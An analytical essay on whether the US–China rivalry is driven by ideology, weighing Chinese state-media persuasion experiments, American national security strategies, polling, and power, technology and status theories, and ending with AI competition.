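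Taiwan is the strongest case for the view that China tries to spread its political system. Beckley and Brands argue that Beijing wants to destabilise Taiwan because a prosperous Chinese democracy disproves the Party's claim that Chinese culture and democracy are incompatible. A successful invasion would end a democracy of more than 23 million people, whatever Beijing's motive. But Beijing has claimed the island since 1949, when another dictatorship ruled it, so Taiwan's democracy cannot be the origin of the claim, though it may well have made the claim more urgent.

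China only partly meets the test of regime promotion. Some of its training and policing assistance helps authoritarian governments stay as they are, but most of its support goes to whoever is in office. Since Mao, China has had no known equivalent of the American regime-change operations O'Rourke counted or of the Soviet record in Eastern Europe, although a covert programme might take decades to come to light, as many American ones did. "Defensive ideology" is the best label for this pattern, but China's defence of its system can still do real harm to people in other countries when it is carried out in their newspapers, universities and police stations.

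### Could the system spread by example?

A political system can also spread because people admire it. The Soviet Union once had such admirers, many drawn by its rapid industrialisation. China's government spends heavily to win admirers. It puts hundreds of millions of dollars a year into one broadcaster, the China Global Television Network (CGTN), according to CISAC's *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally*.

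Daniel Mattingly, Trevor Incerti and four colleagues ran the largest test of whether such messages work, published as *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2025). They recruited people in 19 countries on six continents, including Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Canada, with more than 6,000 participants according to Mazzocco's *Chinese State Media Abroad* (2023). The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups and showed them real videos. The Chinese videos came from CGTN. The American ones came from Voice of America and the regional networks that Washington funds, such as Radio Free Asia (Domino Theory, *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America's*). Published accounts disagree on whether most participants watched two videos or four.

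| Group | What people watched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nature videos | 16% preferred China's political system to America's |
| China | Chinese state media | 54% preferred China's |
| United States | US government-funded media | Preference for America's system rose by 8 percentage points |
| Competition | Both | Preference for China's system rose, but by less than in the China group |

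Afterwards, the researchers also asked what people thought of each government's performance (growth, competent leadership, stability and responsiveness) and its democratic qualities, such as free speech and changes of power through elections (The Diplomat, 2024).

Most people quote the jump from 16 to 54 percent, which Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2022) featured in the abstract of their first version. The abstract of the published article says, more modestly, that the average respondent moved from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. Both descriptions can be true because participants answered on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so anyone who moves one step from three to four switches from one camp to the other. Many small shifts near the centre can therefore produce a large change in the percentages.

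The researchers conclude that Chinese messages persuade better than American ones, but the American messages had little room to improve on their starting point. The Chinese videos raised preference for China's system by 38 points, while the American videos raised preference for America's by 8. If everyone in the control group who did not prefer China's system preferred America's, the American videos had only 16 percent left to win over and won over half of them. The Chinese videos won over 38 of a possible 84 percent, or about 45 percent of them, so by this measure the two sides did about equally well. The imbalance could also explain why people who watched both kinds of video moved towards China, since far more of them started out on the American side. Mazzocco also suggests that America's high starting point may account for part of the difference.

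The Chinese videos seem to have persuaded people by pointing to a record of results. They strengthened the belief that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership, which people can hold without accepting the ideas of Marx or Xi. Respondents in Africa and Latin America were the most likely to prefer China's system, and those in Europe and North America the least likely, even after watching the videos. That pattern fits an appeal based on escaping poverty. The experiment did not test a doctrinal message against a practical one, so it cannot show that doctrine would have failed. Some of the support may also come from people who do not realize that China's system is autocratic. In the control group, 43 percent believed that China was a democracy and 48 percent that its citizens had the right to free speech.

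Support of this kind could also fade quickly if China's growth slows. People who like China because it builds railways have no reason to stay loyal if it stops building them, whereas believers in historical materialism can explain away a recession, as Soviet sympathisers did for decades.

The researchers measured opinions soon after the videos, so they could not tell whether anyone still felt the same a month later. They also chose what people watched. The people CGTN would persuade most are the least likely to watch it by choice, according to later work by Naoki Egami, Mattingly and colleagues. That may be one reason why, by Mazzocco's account of survey data, opinion of China worsened around the world between 2005 and 2018 while Beijing was expanding its foreign media. The effect of a broadcast also cannot show what the broadcaster wanted, since a government that hoped only for investment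 and fewer difficult questions about Xinjiang might commission the same films about growth and good management.

A newer experiment suggests that the effect of pro-China videos depends heavily on who delivers them. For *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), Incerti, Jonathan Elkobi and Mattingly built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained videos by pro-China influencers, some contained Chinese state media, and the rest had neither. Most users could skip videos. The influencers made people more favourable to China and improved their opinion of its economy, culture and political system. State media made people angrier and, among those who could skip videos, less favourable to China. On a four-point scale, each extra minute of influencer content raised favourability by 0.1, and each extra minute of state media lowered it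 by 0.05.

The most persuasive influencer videos showed modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure. The state media clips that backfired worst attacked the United States or displayed Chinese power. This supports the view that China's performance is what persuades people, at least in an audience harder to persuade than most. Beijing's role is difficult to judge because the researchers classed accounts as influencers by what they posted and did not establish who, if anyone, was behind them. They estimate that such an account typically earns $400 to $800 a month, which gives its owner a reason to praise China without any instruction from the Party.

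Incerti and colleagues also asked participants to sign a petition commemorating the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and condemning the Chinese government, to test whether the videos changed what people were willing to do. Participants who had watched the influencers were as likely to sign as those who hadn't.

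## Does the United States treat the rivalry as a contest of political systems?

Even if China's doctrine is mostly defensive, the rivalry would be ideological if American leaders treated it as a struggle over the right way to govern. Many of them described it that way between 2018 and 2024, under a Republican president and then a Democratic one. The White House's December 2025 national security strategy largely dropped the idea.

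### From Pence to Biden

Donald Trump's first administration at first framed the rivalry in terms of power. Its 2017 national security strategy called China and Russia "revisionist powers" that wanted to weaken American influence. Chatham House's *Trump's new national security strategy* (2025) describes the 2017 strategy as a compromise between officials who restrained Trump and officials who encouraged him.

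In October 2018 Vice President Mike Pence tied China's behaviour abroad to its political system. He said China had taken "a sharp U-turn toward control and oppression of its own people", and that a country which oppresses its own people "rarely stops there". If Pence was right, a trade deal cannot remove the danger, because the danger comes from China's political system.

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo went further in July 2020. In a speech at Richard Nixon's presidential library, he complained that decades of engagement had brought no political change inside China. He called Xi a "true believer in a bankrupt totalitarian ideology" and said the United States could not treat China as a normal country. Christopher Layne, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, quotes both men in *How America Can Stop Its Rivalry With China From Spinning Into War*, published in The National Interest,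 and calls Pompeo's speech "a virtual call for regime change". But Pompeo did not propose to overthrow the Party by force or covert action, and he also had an electoral motive. An election was less than four months away, and Layne notes that Republican strategists were advising candidates to blame China for the pandemic.

President Joe Biden kept many of Trump's tariffs and made the contest between democracy and autocracy a theme of his foreign policy. In December 2021 he held a Summit for Democracy with participants from 110 countries, and did not invite China or Russia. Democratic standards evidently explain only part of the guest list. Biden left out Hungary, a NATO ally whose government had weakened its courts and press, but invited Pakistan and the Philippines, whose democratic records were poor.

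Biden's 2022 national security strategy rested on alliances and coordination among democracies, according to Brookings' *How China reads the 2025 US National Security Strategy*. It also named China as the most consequential long-term competitor. But Biden's officials wrote that they did not want a new Cold War and would work with non-democracies that supported the existing international rules. In a separate Indo-Pacific strategy that year, they said their objective was to shape China's surroundings, not to change China. By 2022 the ideology of both governments was defensive, in that each described itself as protecting its own system from the other's.

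### What the White House wrote in 2025

Trump's second administration set out a different doctrine in its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025). It described the president's foreign policy as "not grounded in traditional, political ideology". It promised good relations with other countries "without imposing on them democratic or other social change" at odds with their traditions, and said this was not hypocritical. It also criticised earlier US administrations for spreading "liberal ideology" in Africa and for "hectoring" the Gulf monarchies.

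In their stated doctrines, the United States and China are now probably closer on the principle that outsiders should leave a country's political system alone than the United States and the Soviet Union were at any time before Gorbachev's 1988 speech to the United Nations. Xi asked for almost exactly this restraint when he launched his Global Civilization Initiative.

The chapter on Asia is mostly about economics, which one of its headings calls "the ultimate stakes". The White House described the two countries as "near-peers" and accused China of unfair subsidies, stealing intellectual property, threatening supply chains and exporting the ingredients of fentanyl. It wanted to keep the American lead in technologies such as AI and quantum computing, while building a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing". Like Pompeo, it judged engagement a failure. Pompeo complained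 that China had not become free, whereas the White House complained in 2025 that China "got rich and powerful" and used this to its own advantage. The chapter does not mention the Communist Party, human rights, Hong Kong or Xinjiang.

The passage on Taiwan is the most revealing because the White House explained the island's importance without mentioning that it is a democracy. It based that importance partly on Taiwan's semiconductor industry but "mostly" on its location, which splits Northeast from Southeast Asia and gives access to the Pacific beyond. Truman's case for Turkey was also strategic, but he presented it as part of a universal doctrine. *Beijing Sees Opportunity in U.S. National Security Strategy* (Wang, 2025) reports that Chinese analysts are using the passage to argue that Washington sees Taiwan merely as a geopolitical asset.

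The military commitment remains, whatever the reason for it. The White House promised forces able to deny aggression anywhere in the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, and pressed allies there to spend more. It did not name China as the potential aggressor, but no other country fits. Chatham House's remark that China appears only as an economic competitor is accurate about the wording, but the plans also treat China as a potential military threat.

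The White House still uses some of the language of a contest between systems. It called "our system of government" one of America's greatest advantages and warned that it would not prevail by default. It also wrote that all countries should face a choice between "an American-led world of sovereign countries and free economies" and a parallel world under the influence of distant powers. This resembles Truman's choice between "alternative ways of life", except that Truman made free elections part of the American side. Without that requirement, an absolute monarchy with open markets could join the side the White House now describes.

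Most of the strategy's language about values is in its chapter on Europe. The White House warned of "civilizational erasure" through migration, accused governments of censorship, welcomed the growth of "patriotic European parties", and listed "cultivating resistance" to Europe's current course among its priorities. Chatham House considers this the strategy's most revealing contradiction, since Washington would interfere in the politics of its democratic allies while leaving autocracies alone. During the Cold War, American governments also interfered in allied politics, as in Italy, but to keep Communists out of power. The 2025 policy has no such connection to the rivalry with China, and it makes a bloc of democracies against China harder to hold together.

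### How Chinese analysts read it

Chinese analysts noticed that the White House had not called China a "strategic competitor". Most regard this as "more rhetorical than substantive", according to Brookings, because competition over technology, trade and supply chains continues. They read the National Security Strategy as a temporary compromise between security hawks, officials concerned with industry and trade, and "America First" politicians who want to cut costs and make deals. However, Case, Harvey and Ditter (2025), in *Beijing Starts to Unpack the US National Security Strategy*, found that many of the best-informed Chinese experts saw a major adjustment that could redefine the relationship.

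These readings differ over how much American pressure on China will ease, which is separate from ideology. The label "strategic competitor" describes a rivalry over power, and a government could apply it to a democracy. The readings disagree less about ideology itself. Brookings describes a general view in Beijing that Washington now relies less on values and more on narrow national interest. Ni (2026) wrote in *Change and Continuity in U.S. National Security Strategy*, published in the Party's theoretical journal, that "liberal internationalism" had dominated American strategy since the Second World War and was under growing strain. If these analysts are right, the rivalry has lost much of its ideological content on the American side without becoming much less intense.

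Beijing's official response was minimal because, according to Wang, it wanted to protect its bargaining position before Trump and Xi met in 2026. Scholars at state institutions had the same reason to avoid sounding alarmed or pleased.

### Will the change last?

A strategy document doesn't bind the president who signs it or later presidents. The Pentagon used similarly muted language about China in its own January 2026 strategy, and CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* suggests that the Pentagon wanted to keep Trump's options open. On that reading, the mild tone is partly a diplomatic tactic that Trump could abandon if his talks with Xi went badly.

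Congress has been harsher. *Strategic Dissonance* (Khorbaladze, 2026) contrasts the strategy with the annual defence authorisation act that Trump signed in the same month. The act authorised up to $1 billion in security assistance for Taiwan and restricted American investment in some Chinese technology companies. These provisions reflect fear of Chinese power more than objections to communism, but Congress has also legislated about values. In 2019 it passed the Hong Kong Human Rights and Democracy Act with support from both parties, and it later required sanctions over the treatment of Muslims in Xinjiang. Many people who saw the rivalry as ideological in 2020 are still in politics, and some hold high office. Marco Rubio, a sponsor of the Hong Kong act as a senator, was secretary of state when the White House published the 2025 strategy.

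The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections will give them more influence over China policy from January, but it is unclear how they will use it. Congress can hold hearings and pass sanctions, but the president writes the national strategy and can veto bills. *Affordability vs. Accountability* (Smeltz and Dong, 2026) found that Americans have only modest expectations of what the new lawmakers can achieve. Democratic voters dislike China's government but favour cooperation with it more than Republicans do, so their representatives also receive mixed signals.

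Americans have become less hostile to China since 2023, though most still view it unfavourably. The main figures for 2026 come from the Pew Research Center (Silver and Clancy 2026, *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*) and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (Kafura 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*).

| Measure | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Earlier result, all adults |
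|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable opinion of China (Silver and Clancy, March) | 27% | 18% | 34% | 14% in 2023 |
| China is an enemy (Silver and Clancy, January) | 28% | 44% | 14% | 42% in 2024 |
| Warmth towards China, 0 to 100 (Kafura, July) | 39 | 31 | 45 | 26 in 2024 |

Pew's party figures include independents who lean towards each party. A later Pew survey, from September, again found feelings towards China warmer than in 2021 but cold overall (Clancy, 2026, *Americans' views of China have warmed in recent years*).

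Kafura also reports that 57 percent of Americans in the Chicago Council's survey favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 40 percent wanted the United States to limit the growth of China's power. Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 63 percent wanted to limit China's power, but 57 percent of other Republicans preferred cooperation. Trump's conciliatory policy in 2026 was thus at odds with the views of most of his base.

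In a joint survey by Brookings and the Chicago Council that autumn, both Republicans and Democrats viewed the Chinese Communist Party negatively and the Chinese people favourably, according to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*. Both groups also said that avoiding war was very important, and most Democrats said the same about cooperation on problems such as climate change and arms control. People can evidently dislike a government's ideology and still want agreements with it.

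Public opinion is unlikely to hold Washington to either course, because it moves quickly and partly follows events and leaders. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans with a favourable view of China fell from 38 percent in spring 2018 to 26 percent a year later, before the pandemic but after the tariff war had begun and Pence had given his speech. Opinion has recovered just as quickly. Support for engagement among Generation Z, the youngest adults, rose from 38 to 59 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China*. Deference to Trump cannot explain much of the recovery, because nearly all the improvement that Pew recorded between 2025 and 2026 was among Democrats, only 11 percent of whom trust him to make good decisions about China. Some of them may be reacting against Trump's policies more than reassessing China.

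### Does American liberalism drive the conflict?

In 2020 Layne argued that American ideology, more than Chinese ideology, was pushing the two countries towards war. He thinks American liberals divide the world into good states, which are democracies, and bad states, which they regard as aggressive by nature. On this view, lasting peace requires changing the bad states' governments, and compromise with them is appeasement. Layne adds that American leaders fear a powerful non-liberal state could close important regions to American trade and ideas. He also expects trouble whenever a rising power approaches the strength of the dominant one, and he argues that ideology makes this danger much harder to manage.

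Pence's claim that oppressive countries rarely stop at their own borders fits Layne's account closely, but the history of engagement fits it less well. By Layne's own description, American leaders were just as liberal in the 1990s and 2000s, when they welcomed Chinese trade because they expected it to make China freer. The same beliefs supported friendlier relations then and hostility later, so they alone cannot explain the change. Between the two periods, China had grown much stronger and had not liberalised.

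The opposite view is that American leaders talk about values when they are afraid of losing power. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, defended a version of this view in *It's All About Ideology* (2021), arguing that Washington had turned to ideology because tariffs, sanctions and technology restrictions had failed to stop China's rise. But Pence spoke only three months after the tariff war began, when nobody could have known whether it would work. Li also predicted that ideological confrontation would probably dominate the relationship for a decade or two, but four years later the White House had dropped most of the language he was describing.

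The 2025 strategy fits neither theory well. If liberal ideology were the main cause of the conflict, the conflict should have faded when the White House abandoned that ideology. Instead, Trump raised tariffs sharply in 2025, and lowered them under pressure from Chinese tariffs and restrictions on critical minerals, according to EconoTimes. Both countries kept limits on technology and investment. If rhetoric about values simply rose with fear of China, there should have been more of it in 2025, when the White House was describing China as a near-peer, but there was much less.

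The evidence fits a more modest version of Layne's argument. Competition with China has continued under both kinds of official doctrine, so ideology is probably not its main source. But a president who does not regard the Party as illegitimate can meet its leader and make bargains with less political damage, as Trump did in 2026. One case over less than two years cannot establish this, especially since Trump's interest in deals may explain both the meetings and the milder language.

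### Ideology that changes with the government

Washington's view of Soviet communism was much steadier. Presidents from Truman to Reagan disagreed about how to resist it, but none stopped seeing it as a threat to free societies. Nixon came closest, telling Mao in 1972 that a country's internal philosophy mattered less than its policy towards the rest of the world, and dealing with Moscow in much the same spirit. Even he kept promoting regimes abroad, as in Chile, and other politicians soon brought values back into foreign policy. In late 1974 Congress voted to withhold normal trade terms from the Soviet Union until it allowed freer emigration, chiefly for Jews, and in 1977 President Jimmy Carter made human rights a theme of his foreign policy.

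The recent changes have been faster and larger, and they do not follow party lines. Pompeo's speech and the 2025 strategy both came from Trump administrations. Trump's advisers and the circumstances had changed between them, and Chatham House thinks the strategy is closer to his own views. American ideology towards China therefore seems to depend heavily on which officials prevail within an administration, and their successors can reverse it.

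Chinese leaders have the same reason to discount the milder language. Their suspicion that Washington wants to change China's system is decades older than Pompeo's speech. A leader who holds this suspicion will treat the 2025 doctrine as temporary and want any agreement with Washington to survive a president who thinks as Pompeo did.

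## Do power, technology and status explain the rivalry better than ideology?

Scholars have proposed three main explanations for the rivalry other than ideology: the shift in power as China grows, the contest to lead in the technologies that produce wealth and weapons, and the desire for status, meaning a recognised rank among states. Of the three, power best explains why the rivalry exists, but it explains much less well why Americans fear some strong countries so much more than others.

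### A rising power and a dominant one

The political scientist John Mearsheimer gives the best-known version of the power explanation in *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021). He argues that because no higher authority protects states and no state can be certain of another's intentions, a great power is safest when it dominates its own region and stops any rival from dominating another. Military strength depends on wealth and population, so he expects a huge country that grows rich to build powerful forces and try to control its neighbourhood. The United States did this in the Western Hemisphere, then helped to stop Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union from doing it elsewhere. Mearsheimer expects it to treat China the same way, and he says the same pressures would drive China "even if it were a democracy".

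On his figures, China is a stronger rival than the Soviet Union was. At its peak in the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union had slightly more people than the United States and almost 60 percent of its wealth. In 2021, China had four times as many people as the United States and about 70 percent of its wealth. The Soviet Union had also lost 24 million citizens in the Second World War and had to garrison restless allies in Eastern Europe, whereas China has few allies to control.

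Graham Allison of Harvard reached a similar conclusion from history. In *Destined for War* (2017), he found that twelve of sixteen cases from the past five centuries in which a rising power challenged a ruling one ended in war. He calls the danger of such a war the "Thucydides trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a growing Athens. Other scholars have found flaws in how Allison chose his cases, according to *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* by He and Heeks.

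Two of Allison's four peaceful cases are hard to explain by power alone. One is the Cold War, in which the rivals were powerful and ideologically hostile. In the other, the United States overtook Britain around 1900. The historian Kori Schake, whose essay began the Cato exchange, thinks that transition stayed peaceful partly because British and American leaders had come to see their countries as politically alike.

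Avery Goldstein, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects the two strongest states to compete, as Washington and Moscow did, but thinks geography and military technology affect how dangerous their competition becomes. In 2013 he warned that the United States and China lacked the understanding of each other's vital interests that the superpowers had reached after the Cuban missile crisis. He added that modern conventional forces depend on satellites and communications links that are easy to attack, which gives each side a reason to strike first in a crisis.

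Mearsheimer also thinks geography makes this rivalry more likely than the US–Soviet one to become a shooting war. A war in Europe would have involved huge armies with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither side dared to start one. A war over Taiwan or the South China Sea would mostly involve ships and aircraft, and leaders might believe they could keep it limited. These dangers would exist whatever the two governments believed about capitalism or elections.

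Mearsheimer's own account of the years before 2017 is the main difficulty for his argument. He says four presidents in a row helped China grow because they expected trade to make it democratic, and he calls this possibly the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history. Ikenberry, Nathan and colleagues (2022) debated the charge with him in *A Rival of America's Making*, where the liberal scholar John Ikenberry accepted that trade had not opened China up. If a belief about trade could override the balance of power in the world's strongest state for over two decades, beliefs matter more than Mearsheimer allows. He also gives a large role to Chinese nationalism, with its story of a "century of national humiliation" at foreign hands, which is itself a set of political beliefs.

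Recent events only partly fit his forecast. He expected the rivalry to intensify whoever was president, yet Trump and Xi had eased it by the time they met in Beijing in May 2026. Zheng Wang's *The G-2 Reality* (2026) explains the thaw in terms of power. It argues that each government has learned it can hurt the other but cannot dominate the western Pacific or shut the other out of the world economy. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the same balance of power can support either hostility or bargaining.

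Americans also disagree about how threatening China is. For *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) surveyed 1,270 foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022, asking them to rate from 0 to 6 how much China's overseas infrastructure programme, the Belt and Road Initiative, threatened American interests. They found only weak evidence of the consensus that many writers assume. One programme is a narrow measure of the threat from China, and a question about its navy might have produced more agreement.

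### Inventing a technology or putting it to use

Economic historians call steam power, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies. Such technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries and lead to further inventions that make them more useful. According to an older theory, a country rises by dominating the newest industries, earning monopoly profits and turning them into power. Governments that accept this theory have good reason to want the world's best AI companies.

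Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University thinks this theory emphasizes the wrong stage of technological change. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that what matters is how fast a technology spreads through the whole economy. That usually takes decades and depends on many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local uses. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews his main cases. Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread basic chemical processes and machine tools across many more industries and grew faster. A century later, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but American businesses adopted computers more widely and had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

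Ding's theory makes China look weaker than its inventions suggest. Using data from 2020, he ranked it 14th at innovation but 47th at adoption, according to *China and America are racing to develop the best AI* (2025). Newer figures for AI also favour the United States, though less clearly. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans and 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese used AI. China still had more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million, because its population is so much larger.

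China may now be catching up in diffusion, the stage Ding cares about. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how freely available Chinese models let factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI cheaply. Culbreth's *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who says that "China is running a different kind of race" from the American pursuit of general AI. Ding still expected the contest to last decades, and spoke of a "diffusion marathon" in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026).

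Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, objects that Ding can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that a theory in which shifts of power begin decades before anyone notices gives governments little guidance. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask whether AI might break the historical pattern, since it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. If it did break the pattern, the inventor's advantage could arrive before slower adopters catch up. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument concerns economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A spy agency, for example, might gain a great deal from one very capable model that few businesses use.

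If technological competition drives rivalry, the leading country should clash with any challenger, whatever its government. The United States did clash with Japan in the 1980s. Washington put punitive tariffs on Japanese electronics in 1987 during a dispute over semiconductors, and American officials opposed a Japanese company's attempt to buy the chipmaker Fairchild. But Japan was a democracy and an ally that hosted American troops, and Washington did not treat it as a military enemy. Ding's theory in particular gives governments more reason to train engineers than to fear each other, because a Chinese factory's use of AI does not stop an American factory from using it too. Each government's fear comes instead from what it thinks the other will do with its gains.

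### Rank and recognition

A rising state may also want recognition for its new status. The Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg writes in *Aaron Friedberg's Position* that such states feel driven to challenge the "hierarchies of prestige" that others set up while the rising states were weak. Beckley and Brands say Beijing regards its second-tier place in an American-led world as a "profoundly galling exception" to the historical norm.

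Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko have the most developed theory of how states pursue rank. They borrow it from social psychologists who study how people in low-status groups improve their standing, and describe three strategies:

- **Mobility:** a state adopts the values and practices of the leading states so that they will admit it to their club.
- **Competition:** it tries to equal or beat the leading state at what that state does best.
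- **Creativity:** it seeks prestige in some other field, or persuades others to admire a trait they had looked down on.

Whether a state competes for status depends on whether the group of leading powers seems open to it and whether the ranking of states seems fair and stable. A state that thinks the leading powers will never accept it has more reason to compete.

The Soviet Union tried more than one of these strategies. It competed when it put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and raced the United States to the Moon. Larson and Shevchenko interpret Gorbachev's foreign policy as creativity, because he sought prestige for his country as the originator of a more peaceful kind of world politics. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 looks like mobility, and its naval build-up looks like competition. Xi's Global Civilization Initiative is a fair example of creativity, since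 he uses it to ask other countries to respect China's system as one civilisation's legitimate choice.

The theory explains things that power does not, such as why governments spend so much on feats with little military use. It also suggests that states can make some concessions without giving up much. At the Beijing summit Trump treated Xi as the leader of an equal power, and Zheng Wang considers this respect one reason the meeting went well. The theory's weakness is that almost anything a state does fits one of the three strategies. A new aircraft carrier brings both prestige and firepower, and it is hard to tell which its builders wanted more. Status also depends on shared standards of what deserves admiration, and the two governments disagree about whether a one-party state can deserve it, so a dispute over status can be partly ideological.

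### What Haas means by ideological distance

These three explanations all treat a state's political system as secondary. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Addressing the China Challenge* compares states in Mearsheimer's and Allison's theories to billiard balls, which differ in colour but respond alike when struck. Mark Haas, a political scientist at Duquesne University, argues in his 2005 book *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* that two groups of leaders see each other as more threatening when the principles on which they want to organise politics at home are further apart. He calls this gap ideological distance.

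Haas gives three reasons why ideological differences make governments fear each other. Leaders worry that a rival's example will encourage their opponents at home. They expect countries with opposed principles to become enemies eventually, even if relations are good now. And they misread each other's signals, because each side interprets words and gestures through its own assumptions. All three can happen even if neither government tries to export its system, so ideology could still make the US and China fear each other even though China has no equivalent of the Cominform.

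*Beyond Power Politics* contrasts Haas's work, which covers the French Revolution to the end of the Cold War, with theories that explain threat by power alone. His best evidence is that politicians facing the same balance of power disagreed about which countries to fear. In the 1930s many British and French conservatives feared the Soviet Union at least as much as Nazi Germany, while politicians on the left were readier to ally with Moscow. In the late 1980s American leaders became much less afraid of the Soviet Union as Gorbachev liberalised it, although it still had its nuclear arsenal. Realists such as Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth reply that Gorbachev was retreating because the Soviet economy was failing. Because Soviet power and ideology changed together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

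Nixon's opening to Mao is a harder case for Haas, because the ideological distance was enormous. In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, Haas (2021) tries to explain such exceptions. He argues that whether ideological enemies ally depends on the nature of their differences and on regime vulnerability, meaning how exposed each government is to ideological change at home. A government that feels safe from subversion can work with an ideological enemy against a shared threat, but one that fears subversion may refuse even when it badly needs the help. In *Frenemies*, Haas (2022) notes that these alliances fail as often as they succeed. Britain, France and the Soviet Union failed to agree on one in 1939, even though Germany was arming.

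American attitudes today fit the theory. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call China an enemy, although Democrats talk more about defending democracy abroad. *The Ideological Peace* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its four survey experiments in two countries found that people feel less threatened by democracies and by foreign states that share their left-wing or right-wing views. Republicans may therefore see a Communist government as further from their views than Democrats do. The experiments did not test whether this explains the partisan gap over China, and Democrats may instead be reacting to Trump.

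### Would a democratic China frighten Americans as much?

The clearest way to separate the effects of power from those of ideology would be to compare China with an equally strong democratic China. No such country exists, so scholars argue about what would happen if it did. Mearsheimer's position has been consistent for two decades. He wrote that democracies care about security as much as other states do and that hegemony is the best way for any state to survive, in a passage that The Strategist's *The 'regime security dilemma' in US–China relations* quotes and disputes.

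Friedberg traces the rivalry to both the shift in power and the difference in political systems. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he believes that a truly liberal China would be friendly and that democratisation would end the strategic rivalry. Nathan similarly argues in *Andrew Nathan Responds* that China's rulers have good reason to be suspicious as long as Western governments want to change its political system, and that a democratic government would have less to fear. Pei (2011), in *Peace, Democracy, and Nightmares in China*, adds that a gradual transition would strengthen civil society and place more checks on the leadership and the army. The pace matters because Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder have found that states with weak institutions are especially prone to war while they are becoming democratic, often because politicians compete for votes by appealing to nationalism.

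The National Interest's *Why Democracies Dominate* argues that representative governments accumulate power more effectively, so Washington has reason to fear a democratic transition in China. On this view, a transition would make China stronger even as it narrowed the ideological gap with the United States. Scholars also disagree about whether China's political system helps or hinders its AI research. He and Heeks report that some expect censorship and a weak civil society to hold it back, while others expect centralised decisions and generous state support to speed it up.

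Experiments suggest that regime type does affect public fear. Han, Han and Zhang (2025), in *How China's Multilateral Engagement Shapes Threat Perception Amid Rising Authoritarianism*, gave Americans a report on China's contributions to international organisations. Those who saw only the report found China less threatening, but the effect disappeared among those who also watched a video about China's authoritarianism. According to *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2017), the Chinese public is also more reluctant to use force against democracies, which is hard to explain if the democratic peace rests only on democrats recognising each other.

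Real cases support the same conclusion, though none is a perfect test. Britain let the United States overtake it without a war. Washington had trade disputes with postwar Japan but did not compete with it for control of Asia, and it now encourages the growth of India, the world's most populous country. But Japan depended on American protection and India's economy is a fraction of America's, so neither was an equal. On the other side, the United States made Communist Vietnam a top-level diplomatic partner in 2023, so a Communist government too weak to challenge Washington evidently does not alarm it much.

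A democratic China of equal strength would probably frighten Americans less, but the two countries would still have serious disputes. Beijing's claims in the South China Sea go back to a map the Nationalist government published in 1947, two years before the Communists took power, and a democratic government would find it hard to give up Taiwan. American companies would still want protection from Chinese competitors. But the belief that any Chinese gain is dangerous in itself would probably weaken. Power explains why the United States has a rivalry with China and not with Communist Vietnam, and ideological distance helps explain why that rivalry is so much more hostile than the earlier one with Japan.

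### AI as a test of the explanations

AI is a good test of these explanations because officials and company leaders have described the same competition in terms of power, technology, status and ideology. Each explanation has different implications for what Washington should worry about and how it should treat another democracy's AI.

| Explanation | What should worry Washington most | How it should treat a strong democracy's AI |
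|---|---|---|
| Power | Military and intelligence uses | As a potential threat, like China's |
| Technology | Falling behind in invention or adoption | As commercial competition |
| Status | Losing visible firsts and the title of leader | As a challenge to its rank |
| Ideology | Autocrats using AI to control people | As an asset to the democratic side |

Heads of leading American AI companies have made the ideological case most strongly. In July 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the world faced a choice between a democratic vision of AI and an authoritarian one, with "no third option". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a fuller plan that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead by securing its supply chain and denying chips to its adversaries, then use AI for military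 superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that joined its side. Amodei saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy by itself, so he thought democracies had to bring that outcome about.

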